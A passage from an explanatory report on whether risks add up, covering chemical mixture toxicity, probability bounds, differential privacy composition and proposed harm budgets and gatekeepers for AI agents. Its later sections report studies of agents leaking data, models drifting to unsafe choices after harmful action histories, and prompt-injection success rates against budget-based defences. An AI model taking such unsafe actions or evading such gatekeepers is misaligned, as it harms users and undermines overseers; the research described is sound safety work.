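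Cedergreen concludes that synergy usually matters less than the number of chemicals present. Even if one chemical makes another four times as toxic, three more chemicals of similar strength would have the same effect through addition alone. Most of the synergistic results also came from concentrations far above those in the environment. But the sample could overstate synergy, because researchers tend to test pairs they suspect of interacting, or understate it, because the hardy species they keep in laboratories may be less sensitive than wild ones.

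A broader review by Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2021), *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures*, reached a similar conclusion. The reviewers began with 10,790 papers and ended with 1,220 experiments, according to the EU's food safety authority (EFSA, 2021). They re-examined 557 claims of synergy, antagonism or other departures from additivity, and few of the claimed departures exceeded the normal variation between studies. Backhaus and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, put the share of mixture studies with substantial deviations from additivity at about 5%.

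However, *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health* cites newer work by Kortenkamp that found synergy between certain PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and other hormone-disrupting chemicals at concentrations that occur in people.

In these reviews, dose addition is often accurate to within a factor of two in concentration, but the error in harm can be larger. If the share killed at concentration c is c²/(1 + c²), doubling c from 0.5 to 1 raises deaths from 20% to 50%. A budget based on dose addition therefore needs a margin for error even if it covers only mixtures classified as additive.

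### Why ecologists find more interaction

Results for marine life are very different. *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems* (Crain, Kroeker and Halpern, 2008) combined 171 experiments on pressures such as pollution and changes in salinity. The effects were additive in 26% of experiments, synergistic in 36% and antagonistic in 38%. The average interaction was synergistic, but interactions tended to be antagonistic for whole communities and for organisms such as algae that make their own food, and synergistic for single populations and for animals. Adding a third pressure changed the interaction in about two-thirds of cases and doubled the number of synergies.

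Ecologists' results differ from those of the chemical surveys partly because ecologists usually compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, rather than adding doses. If heat alone kills 60% of the mussels in a tank and pollution alone kills 50%, the sum is 110%. No more than 100% can die, so the result must count as antagonism, even if it is higher than the 80% that independent action predicts. When effects are small and dose-response curves are steep, the same method can make dose addition look like synergy, as it would have in the yeast experiment.

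Two chemicals may act on the same target in one animal, but heat and pollution can affect growth, food supply and predators in different ways. In a 2016 survey of freshwater experiments, Jackson and colleagues classified 41% of responses as antagonistic, 28% as synergistic and 16% as additive. In the remaining 15%, the joint effect was in the opposite direction from what was expected. Adding the separate effects would often have overestimated the harm, but would have underestimated it in more than a quarter of cases.

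*Rethinking our approach to multiple stressor studies in marine environments* (Griffen et al., 2016) notes that the 171 marine experiments came from only 92 published studies. It argues that such experiments have revealed few patterns that help predict how a new pair of pressures will combine. Counting more interactions will not help unless researchers also work out why they occur. The pesticide results support this argument, because biologists understand the enzymes behind most of the known synergies.

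### A mixture factor for European chemicals

EU law on industrial chemicals (REACH) mainly assesses one substance at a time. A company divides the expected exposure to a substance by its safe level, and the result, the *risk quotient*, must not exceed 1. This method works badly when people are exposed to many chemicals, each close to its limit. Calculating a full hazard index would require data on tens of thousands of chemicals. Backhaus and colleagues also note that unidentified substances may account for more than 90% of the toxic effects in environmental and human samples.

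The proposed *mixture allocation factor* (MAF), also called a mixture assessment factor, would lower each chemical's maximum risk quotient from 1 to 1/MAF. With a factor of 5, no chemical could use more than a fifth of the total budget. Five chemicals would then be safe together under dose addition, even if each reached its new limit.

The factor can often be smaller than the number of chemicals. Suppose five chemicals have risk quotients of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, which total 1.27. A factor of 2.5 would cut the first two to 0.4 each and leave the others unchanged, reducing the total to 0.97. A factor of 5 would reduce the total to 0.57, which is safer but restricts the first two chemicals more than the budget requires.

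But a fixed factor does not cap the total. If people were exposed to 100 chemicals with risk quotients of 0.1 each, the total would be 10, yet a factor of 5 would restrict none of them. Stakeholders have discussed factors from 5 to 100. Backhaus and colleagues suggest that regulators could start at 5 and revise the factor as data improve. They also cite a study of declining sperm quality in which combined exposures were 5 to 100 times the acceptable total, so a factor of 5 might be too low for some groups of chemicals.

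Opponents argue that chemicals below their individual limits pose negligible risk together, because most act independently and existing safety margins are large. Backhaus and colleagues reply that the limits do not guarantee zero effect and that regulators designed the margins for uncertainty about single chemicals, not mixtures. The yeast experiment supports their first point but does not show how large the factor should be, which depends on the chemicals people encounter.

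The proposal has lost its main route into law, a wider reform of REACH. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version of the reform in September 2025. On 27 April 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced that the European Commission would not put the reform forward. Chemical industry groups supported the decision, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*, while civil society groups had criticised the industry's lobbying against the reform.

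The European Commission could still introduce the mixture assessment factor by amending REACH's technical annexes, according to ChemLinked's *EU Commission confirms to shelve full REACH revision*. On 19 August 2026, the Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* drew attention to the proposal but said that no major changes to REACH were likely soon. National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026) reported that EU law still did not require the factor in September.

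## Can probabilities of harm be added when the harms interact?

Toxicologists have to choose between rules for combining harms, and ecologists often find that no simple rule works. A budget can avoid part of this problem by adding up the probabilities that actions go wrong, instead of the harms they do. Two theorems about such sums hold regardless of how the failures are related.

### Two sums that do not need independence

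Let A and B be two events, such as failures caused by two different actions. Adding P(A) and P(B) counts twice the outcomes in which both happen, so

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A or B) is at most P(A) + P(B). We can include a third event by treating "A or B" as a single event and repeating the step, and further events in the same way. This gives the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

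The second theorem, *linearity of expectation*, concerns averages. Let X be 1 if the first action fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y do the same for the second. The expected number of failures is the average of X + Y over all possible outcomes w, weighted by their probabilities p(w):

E(X + Y) = Σ p(w)[X(w) + Y(w)] = Σ p(w)X(w) + Σ p(w)Y(w) = E(X) + E(Y).

Since E(X) is the probability that the first action fails, the expected number of failures in any series of actions equals the sum of the actions' failure probabilities. Neither proof depends on whether one failure makes another more likely.

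Consider an agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The probabilities add up to 0.01.

| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one | Expected number | Number when something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two together | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.995% | 0.01 | Almost always 1 |
| All together | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 10,000 |

The last case could arise if every action depended on the same hidden flaw, as when copies of one AI model share a weakness. The expected number of failures is the same in all three cases, but in the first two, about one run in 100 has a single failure, while in the third, one run in a million has 10,000 failures.

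The sum does limit the chance of mass failures. If the chance of 100 or more failures is q, those outcomes contribute at least 100q to the expected number of failures. The expected number is 0.01, so q is at most one in 10,000. This bound follows from *Markov's inequality* and also does not require the failures to be independent. If they are independent, the chance of 100 or more is far smaller.

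The sum of the failure probabilities does not determine expected harm if the harm from one failure depends on how many others occur. For example, 10,000 actions might each have a 0.000001 probability of failure, with harm equal to the square of the number of failures. If no two failures can happen together, expected harm is 0.01. If all the actions fail together or not at all, it is 10,000² × 0.000001 = 100, which is 10,000 times as much for the same sum of probabilities.

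The union bound is also uninformative when the sum is large. If each of the 10,000 actions had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of failure, the sum would be 1, and the upper bound on the chance of at least one failure would be 100%. If the failures were independent, the actual chance would be about 63%.

### Risks that depend on earlier actions

The theorems are about the true probability of each failure, which may differ from the one a gatekeeper uses. Suppose deleting a file has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying important data while backups are running, but a one-in-a-hundred chance when they are off. A gatekeeper that assigns one in a million to every deletion will underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000 after an earlier action has switched off the backups.

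The remedy is to count each action against the budget at its probability of failure given everything that has happened so far. This probability, averaged over all possible histories, equals the action's overall chance of failure. So if the gatekeeper always stops the agent before the total would exceed 0.01, the expected number of failures is at most 0.01. The chance of at least one failure is then at most 1%, even if the agent chooses later actions based on earlier results.

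A harder problem is harm that no single action causes by itself, such as the database leak, because a list of single-action failures leaves it out. The gatekeeper could add an event for each pair of actions, but 10,000 actions form almost 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. Even if each pair had only a one-in-a-billion chance of jointly causing harm, the pairs would add 5 percentage points to the sum, five times the total for the single actions.

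### Charging each action for what it adds

Listing combinations is unnecessary if each action is charged its *marginal harm*, the extra harm it does given everything done before it. For three actions,

H(1, 2, 3) = H(1) + [H(1, 2) − H(1)] + [H(1, 2, 3) − H(1, 2)].

Everything on the right cancels except H(1, 2, 3), so the charges add up to the total harm. This holds for any number of actions and any pattern of synergy, antagonism or thresholds. It also holds when order matters, as long as H is defined on sequences of actions.

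In the database example, copying the data first adds a charge of 0, and opening the folder then adds 1. If the folder is opened first, copying the data adds 1. When two messages leak the same secret, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Marginal charges also solve the two-password problem, which fixed charges could not. After one half of a password is public, publishing its other half adds 1, while publishing half of the other password adds 0.

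The drawback of this exactness is that the action alone doesn't determine how much to deduct from the budget. The same command might use none of the budget in the morning and all of it in the afternoon, so no fixed list of deductions can be right. Two agents that share a budget also need a common record of what both have done, or each may approve its half of a leak and deduct nothing.

The identity also doesn't help anyone predict harm. It holds for every possible H, including one in which the last of 1,000 harmless-looking actions causes a disaster. To calculate that action's charge in advance, the gatekeeper has to recognise what the whole sequence would do. Marginal charges are also a poor guide to blame, because whoever completes a harmful combination is charged for all the harm it causes.

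### Adding hazard rates

Engineers often describe risk over time with a *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next short interval, given no failure so far, expressed per unit of time. Suppose a server's disk has a hazard rate of 0.02 a year and its power supply has a rate of 0.03. If they fail independently, the chance that both survive a short time t is approximately

(1 − 0.02t)(1 − 0.03t) = 1 − 0.05t + 0.0006t².

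The last term becomes negligible as t shrinks, so the combined hazard rate is 0.05, the sum of the two.

Over ten years, the server accumulates a total hazard of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The chance that it fails in that time is 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%, which is less than 50% because the hazard applies only while the server has not yet failed. The accumulated hazard still works as a budget because the chance of failure depends only on it and rises with it.

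If the failures are related, the sum can be too high or too low. It is too high if the only danger to either part is a power surge that destroys both. If surges occur at a rate of 0.02, each part has a hazard rate of 0.02 and so does the server, but adding the two parts' rates gives 0.04. If an ageing power supply overheats the disk, a disk hazard rate measured with healthy power supplies is too low, and the sum may be too low as well, as it was for asbestos and smoking.

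Engineers can avoid this by observing complete servers and recording how often each part fails first. Those rates add up even when the parts affect each other, unless both fail at the same instant. But a disk's rate measured in one kind of server may not apply in another.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Many small accidents and one enormous one can have the same average loss, so banks and insurers also measure extreme losses. *Value at risk* at the 95% level is the smallest amount that losses stay within at least 95% of the time. *Expected shortfall* at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

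In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have and called measures with all four "coherent". One is *subadditivity*, meaning that the risk of two losses together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. The mathematicians Embrechts and Wang call this the key property that distinguishes coherent measures such as expected shortfall from value at risk.

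Suppose two independent actions each have a 4% chance of losing $100 and otherwise lose nothing. Each has a 96% chance of no loss, so its value at risk at the 95% level is zero, and a budget that added the two figures would total zero. But the chance that neither action loses money is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so the value at risk of the pair is $100.

The same flaw could disable a limit on AI actions. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss, its value at risk at the 99.9% level is zero. A gatekeeper that added up these figures could approve any number of actions without using any of its budget.

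Expected shortfall here is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For one action, those cases are the 4% in which it loses $100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing. The average loss is $80, so the figures for the two actions add up to $160. For the pair, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% of cases in which both actions lose money and another 4.84% in which only one does, for an average loss of $103. If the two losses always happened together, the average would be $160.

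The sum of two actions' expected shortfalls is always at least as high as the expected shortfall of their combined loss. The proof again uses linearity. In the worst 5% of cases for the combined loss, the average combined loss is the first action's average loss plus the second's. Neither of these averages can be higher than that action's average over its own worst 5% of cases, which is its expected shortfall.

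Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the definition needs care when losses come in jumps. The proof works only if the average covers exactly 5% of the probability, and an average of all losses at or above the value at risk can cover more. For a single action in the example, the value at risk is zero, so this average covers every case and comes to $4. For the pair, it covers only losses of at least $100 and comes to $102, far more than $4 + $4.

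Subadditivity also assumes that the combined loss is the sum of the separate losses. But a merger between two banks, for example, can let losses spread in ways that were not possible before. The merged bank may then lose more than the two would have lost in total had they stayed apart, and no measure of their separate risks will account for the difference.

### Differential privacy as a working budget

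Computer scientists have designed a cumulative budget to account for combinations. It limits what people can learn about any individual from statistics about a group. Without such a limit, someone could get exact counts from an employer's database of how many employees have HIV and how many employees other than Alice have it. Neither count reveals Alice's status by itself, but subtracting the second from the first does.

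*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. A query is ε-differentially private if adding or changing one person's record can multiply or divide the probability of any answer by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, Alice's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. For a count, the database can achieve this by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε, here 10, which hides the difference of 1 that would expose Alice.

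*Basic composition* is the rule that the ε values of successive queries add up. The probability of a series of answers is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. One person's record changes each factor by at most e^ε for that query. It therefore changes the product by at most

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ × e^ε₃ × … = e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + …).

The two questions about Alice thus have a combined privacy loss of at most 0.2. An exact answer to the first question would have no finite ε, because Alice's record could change it with certainty. A query's ε reflects the most it could reveal about someone, whatever the person asking already knows, so a dangerous query can't be counted as zero, unlike the two steps of the database leak.

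Basic composition becomes expensive when there are many queries. With 10,000 queries at ε = 0.001, the total is 10, which allows the probability of some series of answers to change by a factor of about 22,000. *Advanced composition* gives a much lower total in exchange for a small probability δ that the privacy loss exceeds it. In the version given by Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, k queries with the same ε have a total of

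kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

With δ set at one in a million, the total for the same 10,000 queries is 0.54, a factor of only 1.7. The total is lower because each noisy answer may strengthen or weaken an observer's suspicion about Alice. Over many answers these effects partly cancel, so the likely total grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries. For fewer than 28 queries at this ε, basic composition gives the lower total. Smith (2025) states in *Lecture 10*, a set of university lecture notes, that basic composition is also the best possible rule when δ must be zero.

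### Queries chosen in the light of earlier answers

Earlier composition theorems let analysts choose each question after seeing previous answers, but only if they fixed the number of queries and every ε in advance. In practice, analysts may stop when they find something interesting, or use a larger ε to get a more precise answer when a result is unclear. Rogers and colleagues therefore studied two tools for analysts who decide as they go. A *privacy filter* stops the queries before they exceed a preset budget, while a *privacy odometer* gives a running upper limit on the privacy lost so far.

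They proved that adding up the ε values works for both, even when analysts choose those values along the way. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the theory to the 2020 US census, states the condition that the sum must stay within the limit for every possible sequence of answers.

But putting the chosen values into the advanced formula does not always give a valid limit. The formula assumes that the number of queries is fixed beforehand, and it allows for an unlucky run of answers up to that point. An analyst who watches the answers can stop at the worst moment, and a fluctuating total is more likely to be high at some point than at one particular point. Rogers and colleagues found a filter that worked, but its limit was looser than the advanced formula's by a constant factor. They also proved that an odometer sometimes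 has to be looser than a filter.

Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed almost all of the extra penalty for using filters. Each query's ε must hold given all the earlier answers, which is the same condition the probability budget needed. Their filter keeps a running total of ε², which must not exceed 0.01 in this example. With δ at one in a million, that limit guarantees a total privacy loss of at most 0.53. An analyst could make 5,000 queries at ε = 0.001 and then, after seeing the answers, use the other half of the budget on 50 queries at ε = 0.01.

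 The limit of 0.01 applies to the sum of the squares, so doubling a query's ε quadruples its charge.

Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved a similar result for another measure of privacy, μ. Suppose someone tries to tell from a query's answer whether the data included Alice's record. The query has a given μ if this is at least as hard as telling which of two equally wide bell curves a number was drawn from, when the curves' centres are μ standard deviations apart. Queries with μ of 3 and 4 have a combined μ of √(3² + 4²) = 5, not 7.

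ε and μ each reduce everything a query might reveal to one number, which usually overstates the risk. More exact accounting keeps a curve for each query. For each false-alarm rate, the curve gives the lowest rate at which an observer could miss Alice's presence in the data. A natural filter would combine the curves of the queries so far and stop when the result crossed a preset limit.

Two teams independently proved that this filter can fail. In *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) give an example in which an analyst makes one query and then chooses between two ways to continue. One reveals more to an observer who tolerates few false alarms, and the other to an observer who tolerates many. The combined curve stays within the limit whichever way the analyst continues, but an analyst who chooses based on the first answer can learn more than the limit allows.

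*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, apart from some unusual queries, the natural filter works for every possible limit only if, of any two permitted combinations of queries, one is at least as revealing as the other in every respect. This always holds when privacy loss is measured by a single number, but it can fail when the loss is described by a curve, because two curves can cross. For the common limit stated as an ε and a δ, the true values are worse than the intended ones by at most a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds. Simply adding ε values remains valid because the sum discards the details that an analyst could exploit.

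### Why a spent privacy budget is not a measure of damage

The total ε limits what the answers could have revealed, and they may have revealed much less. Suppose a survey asks a yes-or-no question, and each person's device reports the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite answer 25% of the time. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1. Asking the same question twice, with new randomness each time, brings the total to 2.2.

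Two "yes" reports are nine times as likely to come from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, which is the worst case the budget allows for. One "yes" and one "no" are equally likely to come from either person, so the observer learns nothing, but the budget still falls by 2.2.

Even in the worst case, ε measures a change in probabilities, not an amount of harm. It is the same whether the question is about HIV or a favourite colour. If someone has a 1% chance of losing their insurance when their record is left out of the data, a total ε of 1 keeps that chance below 2.8% when the record is included. A total of 10 gives no useful limit, but it doesn't mean anyone has lost their insurance.

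The guarantee also covers only the increased risk to a person's privacy from taking part in a database, as Dwork explains in *Differential Privacy*. If a study finds that smokers are more likely to develop an illness, an insurer may raise premiums for every smoker, including those who never took part. That harm doesn't count against the privacy budget, because it would have happened with or without any one person's record.

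## What do proposed budgets for AI actions add up?

Designers of a privacy budget can prove an upper limit on the privacy lost through each query. Nobody can yet prove such a limit on the harm from an email or a bank transfer, so people who propose budgets for AI actions have to estimate how much each action should count against the budget. They combine these estimates in different ways, and two of the best-known proposals do not add them up.

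### Limits on policies and single decisions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier calculates how well the system meets the specification according to the model.

In their formal definition, the specification gives a single score between 0 and 1 to a whole *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses its actions in every situation. It does not count individual actions against a budget. If the score is the probability that a run does no serious harm, it already includes any thresholds, order effects and interactions that the world model represents. The approach therefore does not need to assume that harms add up, but it needs a model that can predict the effects of a whole course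 of action.

Risks still accumulate through errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that a verifier has proved safe for n steps, using a model whose chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε. They put the chance that the policy is safe in reality at (1 − ε)^n or higher. If ε is one in 10,000, that is about 90% for 1,000 steps. The formula requires the chance of error at each step to be at most ε given no earlier errors. Otherwise, the union bound gives the lower figure 1 − nε.

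They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but the risk still accumulates across periods. One hundred periods, each with a 0.1% chance of harm, can add up to a 10% chance.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) limits the risk of each action. Nobody knows which theory of the world is correct, so the true probability of harm is unknown. The paper's gatekeeper instead uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts. It ranks the theories by their probability given the evidence, and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

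Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and α is 0.1. The second theory counts as plausible because 30 is a third of 90 (60 + 30), but the third doesn't, because 8 is less than a tenth of 98 (60 + 30 + 8). If an action's chance of causing harm is 0.1% under the first theory, 2% under the second and 50% under the third, the gatekeeper uses 2%. If α were 0.05, the third theory would also count as plausible, and the gatekeeper would use 50%.

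Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every decision in a run at once, however long the run lasts. This requires α to be less than δ times the probability initially assigned to the true theory. If δ and that initial probability are both 1%, α must be below 0.0001, so the gatekeeper must account for some very unlikely theories.

Uncertainty about which theory is true therefore adds δ only once, but the risk from the actions themselves still builds up. If the gatekeeper allows any action with a bound of C or less, the chance of harm over n actions can be as high as nC + δ. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of harm, have about a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

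They also tested gatekeepers in a simulated game of up to 25 rounds, in which an agent chose among ten options and an unusually high payoff caused an explosion that ended the game. One gatekeeper used the true probability of an explosion for every choice. With a low limit on the risk of each action, it prevented nearly all explosions, but with a limit of 10%, explosions were common over the whole game even though the risk figures were exact.

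Adding up the bounds would close this gap. Each bound takes account of everything observed so far, as a budget of probabilities requires. If the gatekeeper stopped the agent before the bounds added up to more than B, the chance of any harm would be at most B + δ. But the bounds are deliberately pessimistic, so the budget could run out long before the true risk reached B. In the game, the most cautious settings rejected almost every action even without a cumulative limit.

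### Limits on expected cost

A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of a series of decisions. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which earns a reward. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, each action also has a cost, and the agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost within a limit.

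Suppose an agent answers 100 customer requests, and each mistake costs $100. A quick answer earns 2 points and has a 3% chance of a mistake, so its expected cost is $3. A careful answer earns 1 point and has a 1% chance of a mistake, so its expected cost is $1. If the total expected cost is limited to $200, the agent can give 50 quick answers and 50 careful ones, which earns 150 points. The expected costs add up even if one mistake makes others more likely, because expectation is linear.

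The limit applies only to the average, so it also allows a policy that loses $20,000 in 1% of runs and nothing in the rest.

The sum also depends on whether the state records what makes a later action dangerous. In the database leak, suppose the state shows which folder the agent is working in but not what the folder contains. Making the folder public must then count as the same number of expected leaks whether or not the database is in it. If agents had copied the database into the folder in 10% of past runs, the estimate would be 0.1 leaks each time an agent made the folder public. A limit of 0.2 expected leaks per run would therefore allow an agent to make it public in every run. But an agent that always copied the database there first would cause a leak every time, while the estimate stayed at 0.1.

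The problem is solved if the state also includes whether the folder contains the database. The amount deducted from the budget for opening the folder can then equal its marginal harm, and these amounts add up correctly for any policy.

### Remaining budget and relevant history

If a limit must hold in every run, not just on average, the agent needs to know how much of its budget it has already used. Designers can include the remaining budget in the agent's state, but that does not record which actions the agent has taken. Suppose two agents have the same budget and have used none of it. One has copied the database into the folder, and the other has read a public web page. Only the first agent would cause a leak by opening the folder. To check whether an action fits within the remaining budget, the agent therefore also needs its history, which determines how much of the budget the action would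 use.

A gatekeeper without the history has to block many harmless actions, and *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how well it can do. Suppose 20% of runs lead to an email that would leak private data, and the other 80% lead to a harmless email that looks the same to the gatekeeper. To keep leaks to 5% of runs, it can let through only 25% of the emails, so it has to block 75% of the harmless ones.

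But a complete record of a long run may be too large to use. *SafetyDrift* (2026) proposes summarizing the run by the data the agent has accessed, the capabilities it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. It then calculates the probability that an agent in a given state will eventually break a safety rule.

Suppose an agent without private data has a 10% chance at each step of reading some and a 10% chance of finishing its task. Once it has private data, it has a 20% chance at each step of leaking it and a 5% chance of finishing, so its chance of an eventual leak is 0.20/0.25 = 80%. Before it reads any, its chance of an eventual leak is half that, 40%, because it is equally likely to read private data or finish first. Reading the data does no harm in itself but raises the risk of a leak by 40 percentage points.

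A budget could charge the agent those 40 points when it reads the data, instead of waiting until the leak. These charges would add up, as marginal charges do, but they would have to include refunds, because finishing the task safely reduces the risk from 80% to zero. They would also depend on predictions of what the agent will do next. *SafetyDrift* reports sharp "points of no return" in some types of task but not in others, so probabilities measured on one type may be wrong for another.

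An agent's history can also change its behaviour. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave AI models a log of three harmful earlier actions and asked them to choose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. When the prompt also asked for consistency, one harmful action in the log was enough to push Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview towards unsafe choices, while it took three to do the same to GPT-5.5. With the same request for consistency and a log of safe actions, models chose an unsafe option less than 7% of the time. A fixed failure probability for each type of action could therefore be wrong even if the harm from each failure never changed.

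### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Some designers penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires, instead of estimating harm directly. *Relative reachability* penalises the agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Breaking a vase, unlike moving it, makes every state with the vase intact unreachable. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises the agent for changes in how well it could pursue a set of other goals.

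Both methods need a baseline. A *whole-course baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. A *stepwise baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step, given everything it has already done.

Suppose an agent fells one tree per step in a forest of 1,000, and a stepwise rule lets each step change up to 0.2% of the forest. The rule permits every step, but after 500 steps half the forest is gone. Measured against the whole-course baseline, the change is 50%. The stepwise changes also add up to 50%, and a limit of 5% on their sum would stop the agent after 50 trees. The agent can do so much damage because the rule limits each step separately, not because it uses a stepwise baseline.

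If nothing changes unless the agent acts, the changes at each step always add up to at least the overall change from start to finish, and they can add up to much more. An agent that moves a sofa three metres and then moves it back has moved it six metres in total, but the sofa ends up where it started. The sum is therefore a safe upper bound on the overall change, but it also counts harmless round trips.

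This bound fails when effects are delayed. Suppose an agent lights a slow fuse that will blow up a building, but could still put it out. Under relative reachability, lighting the fuse adds very little penalty, because the agent can still reach almost every state in which the building is intact. If the agent then does nothing, each later step matches its stepwise baseline and adds no penalty, so the building blows up with almost none of the budget used. A whole-course baseline would count the explosion in full, because nobody would have lit the fuse without the agent.

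*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) acknowledges a related problem. The penalty omits side effects that would also occur if the agent did nothing at that step. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so the penalty omits any damage that a crash would cause anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define such a baseline for every task.

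The whole-course baseline has a different flaw, which is that it can encourage an agent to undo its own work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. A stepwise baseline would penalize it for putting the vase back. The whole-course comparison also becomes more speculative as a run gets longer, because it requires predicting what would have happened if the agent had never acted.

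### Budgets for language-model agents

The method in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* resembles a constrained Markov decision process, except that it limits unusually high costs instead of the average cost. Its state includes the accumulated cost and the task history, such as the user's request and earlier tool results. Before each action, the method samples possible outcomes and estimates the cost of each. It then calculates a version of expected shortfall that gives the most weight to the worst outcomes, and allows the action only if the result fits within the remaining budget.

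After an action, the method deducts only the harm that actually occurred, so it doesn't limit the total risk from repeated gambles. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing 90 units of harm and otherwise causes none. If the worst 5% of cases all have equal weight, their average harm is 18, so a budget of 20 allows the action. It usually causes no harm, so the agent can try it again with the whole budget intact. After ten attempts, the chance of causing 90 units of harm is almost 10%, and the average harm in the worst 5% of runs is 90. Giving more weight to the worst cases changes these numbers but does not remove the problem. A budget that limited the risk of the whole run would have to deduct something for each gamble, including those that cause no harm.

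In tests on Agent Security Bench, the method still cut the average success rate of malicious instructions in the user's prompt from 77% to 45%, and of those hidden in tool results from 49% to 30%. For one model, Llama 3 70B, removing the budget raised the success rate of attacks in the user's prompt from 43.5% to 87.75%, the same as with no defence. Keeping the budget but removing the model of how risk develops between steps raised it only to 50.75%. These results show the budget check was useful, but the main experiments did not compare adding costs with any other way of combining them.

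In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a budget helps. Their system estimates an action's expected harm by multiplying the probability that it will fail by the damage a failure would do. It uses this estimate to decide whether to run the action immediately, verify it, try it in an isolated environment or ask a human to approve it. An optional budget limits the total expected harm from actions that run immediately.

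In simulated tasks of 20 actions each, 7.0% of tasks had a seriously harmful failure without the budget and 11.8% had one with it, using the same amount of computation. Once the budget ran out, the system used its checks on whatever actions came next, including low-risk ones, whereas without the budget it could concentrate on the most dangerous actions. The version with the budget also sent fewer actions to humans (4.3% compared with 8.7%), so some of the difference reflects less human effort rather than worse use of it.

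The budget is guaranteed to limit expected harm only if each action's charge is at least its true expected harm. In the simulation, the charge was too low for 54% of the actions that ran immediately. Together, the actions that ran immediately still exceeded a budget of 0.08 by only 2%, presumably because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out. But the budget did not count the harm that remained after verification or approval, about half of all harm.

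The simulation could not show whether harms add up, because Zhang and colleagues calculated each task's harm by adding the damage from its failed actions. The simulation could not produce a leak caused by two actions that are each harmless alone. The result is therefore evidence about how best to use a limited number of checks when harms are additive.

Yu and colleagues avoid the need for additive harms within a run by recording only whether any harm has occurred. Their budget limits the expected share of runs with at least one harmful event. To set the gatekeeper's strictness, they replay logged runs and find the most permissive setting for which

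(harmful runs + 1) / (all runs + 1)

stays within the limit. With 492 logged runs and a limit of 10%, they can accept at most 48 harmful runs. The guarantee holds on average if future runs resemble the logged ones. Interactions between actions do not affect it as long as the record recognises the harm they cause. But ten leaks in one run count the same as one, so the budget gives no reason to prevent further leaks after the first.

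Yu and colleagues compared this with a limit on the share of steps that are harmful. If every run has 20 steps and ends in a leak, every run is harmful but only 5% of steps are. In replays of AgentDojo tasks, the gatekeeper with this per-step limit stayed within it, but at three of the four reported settings, as many runs were harmful as with no gatekeeper. Part of the difference between the two methods may be because the per-step gatekeeper was given only the current action.

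*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem within a single action. In an email, a wrong recipient can do far more harm than an odd phrase. Yet if the recipient is always wrong and the other 19 fields are always right, the overall error rate is only 5%. The paper therefore sets a separate risk budget for each type of field, much as toxicologists can calculate a separate hazard index for each organ.

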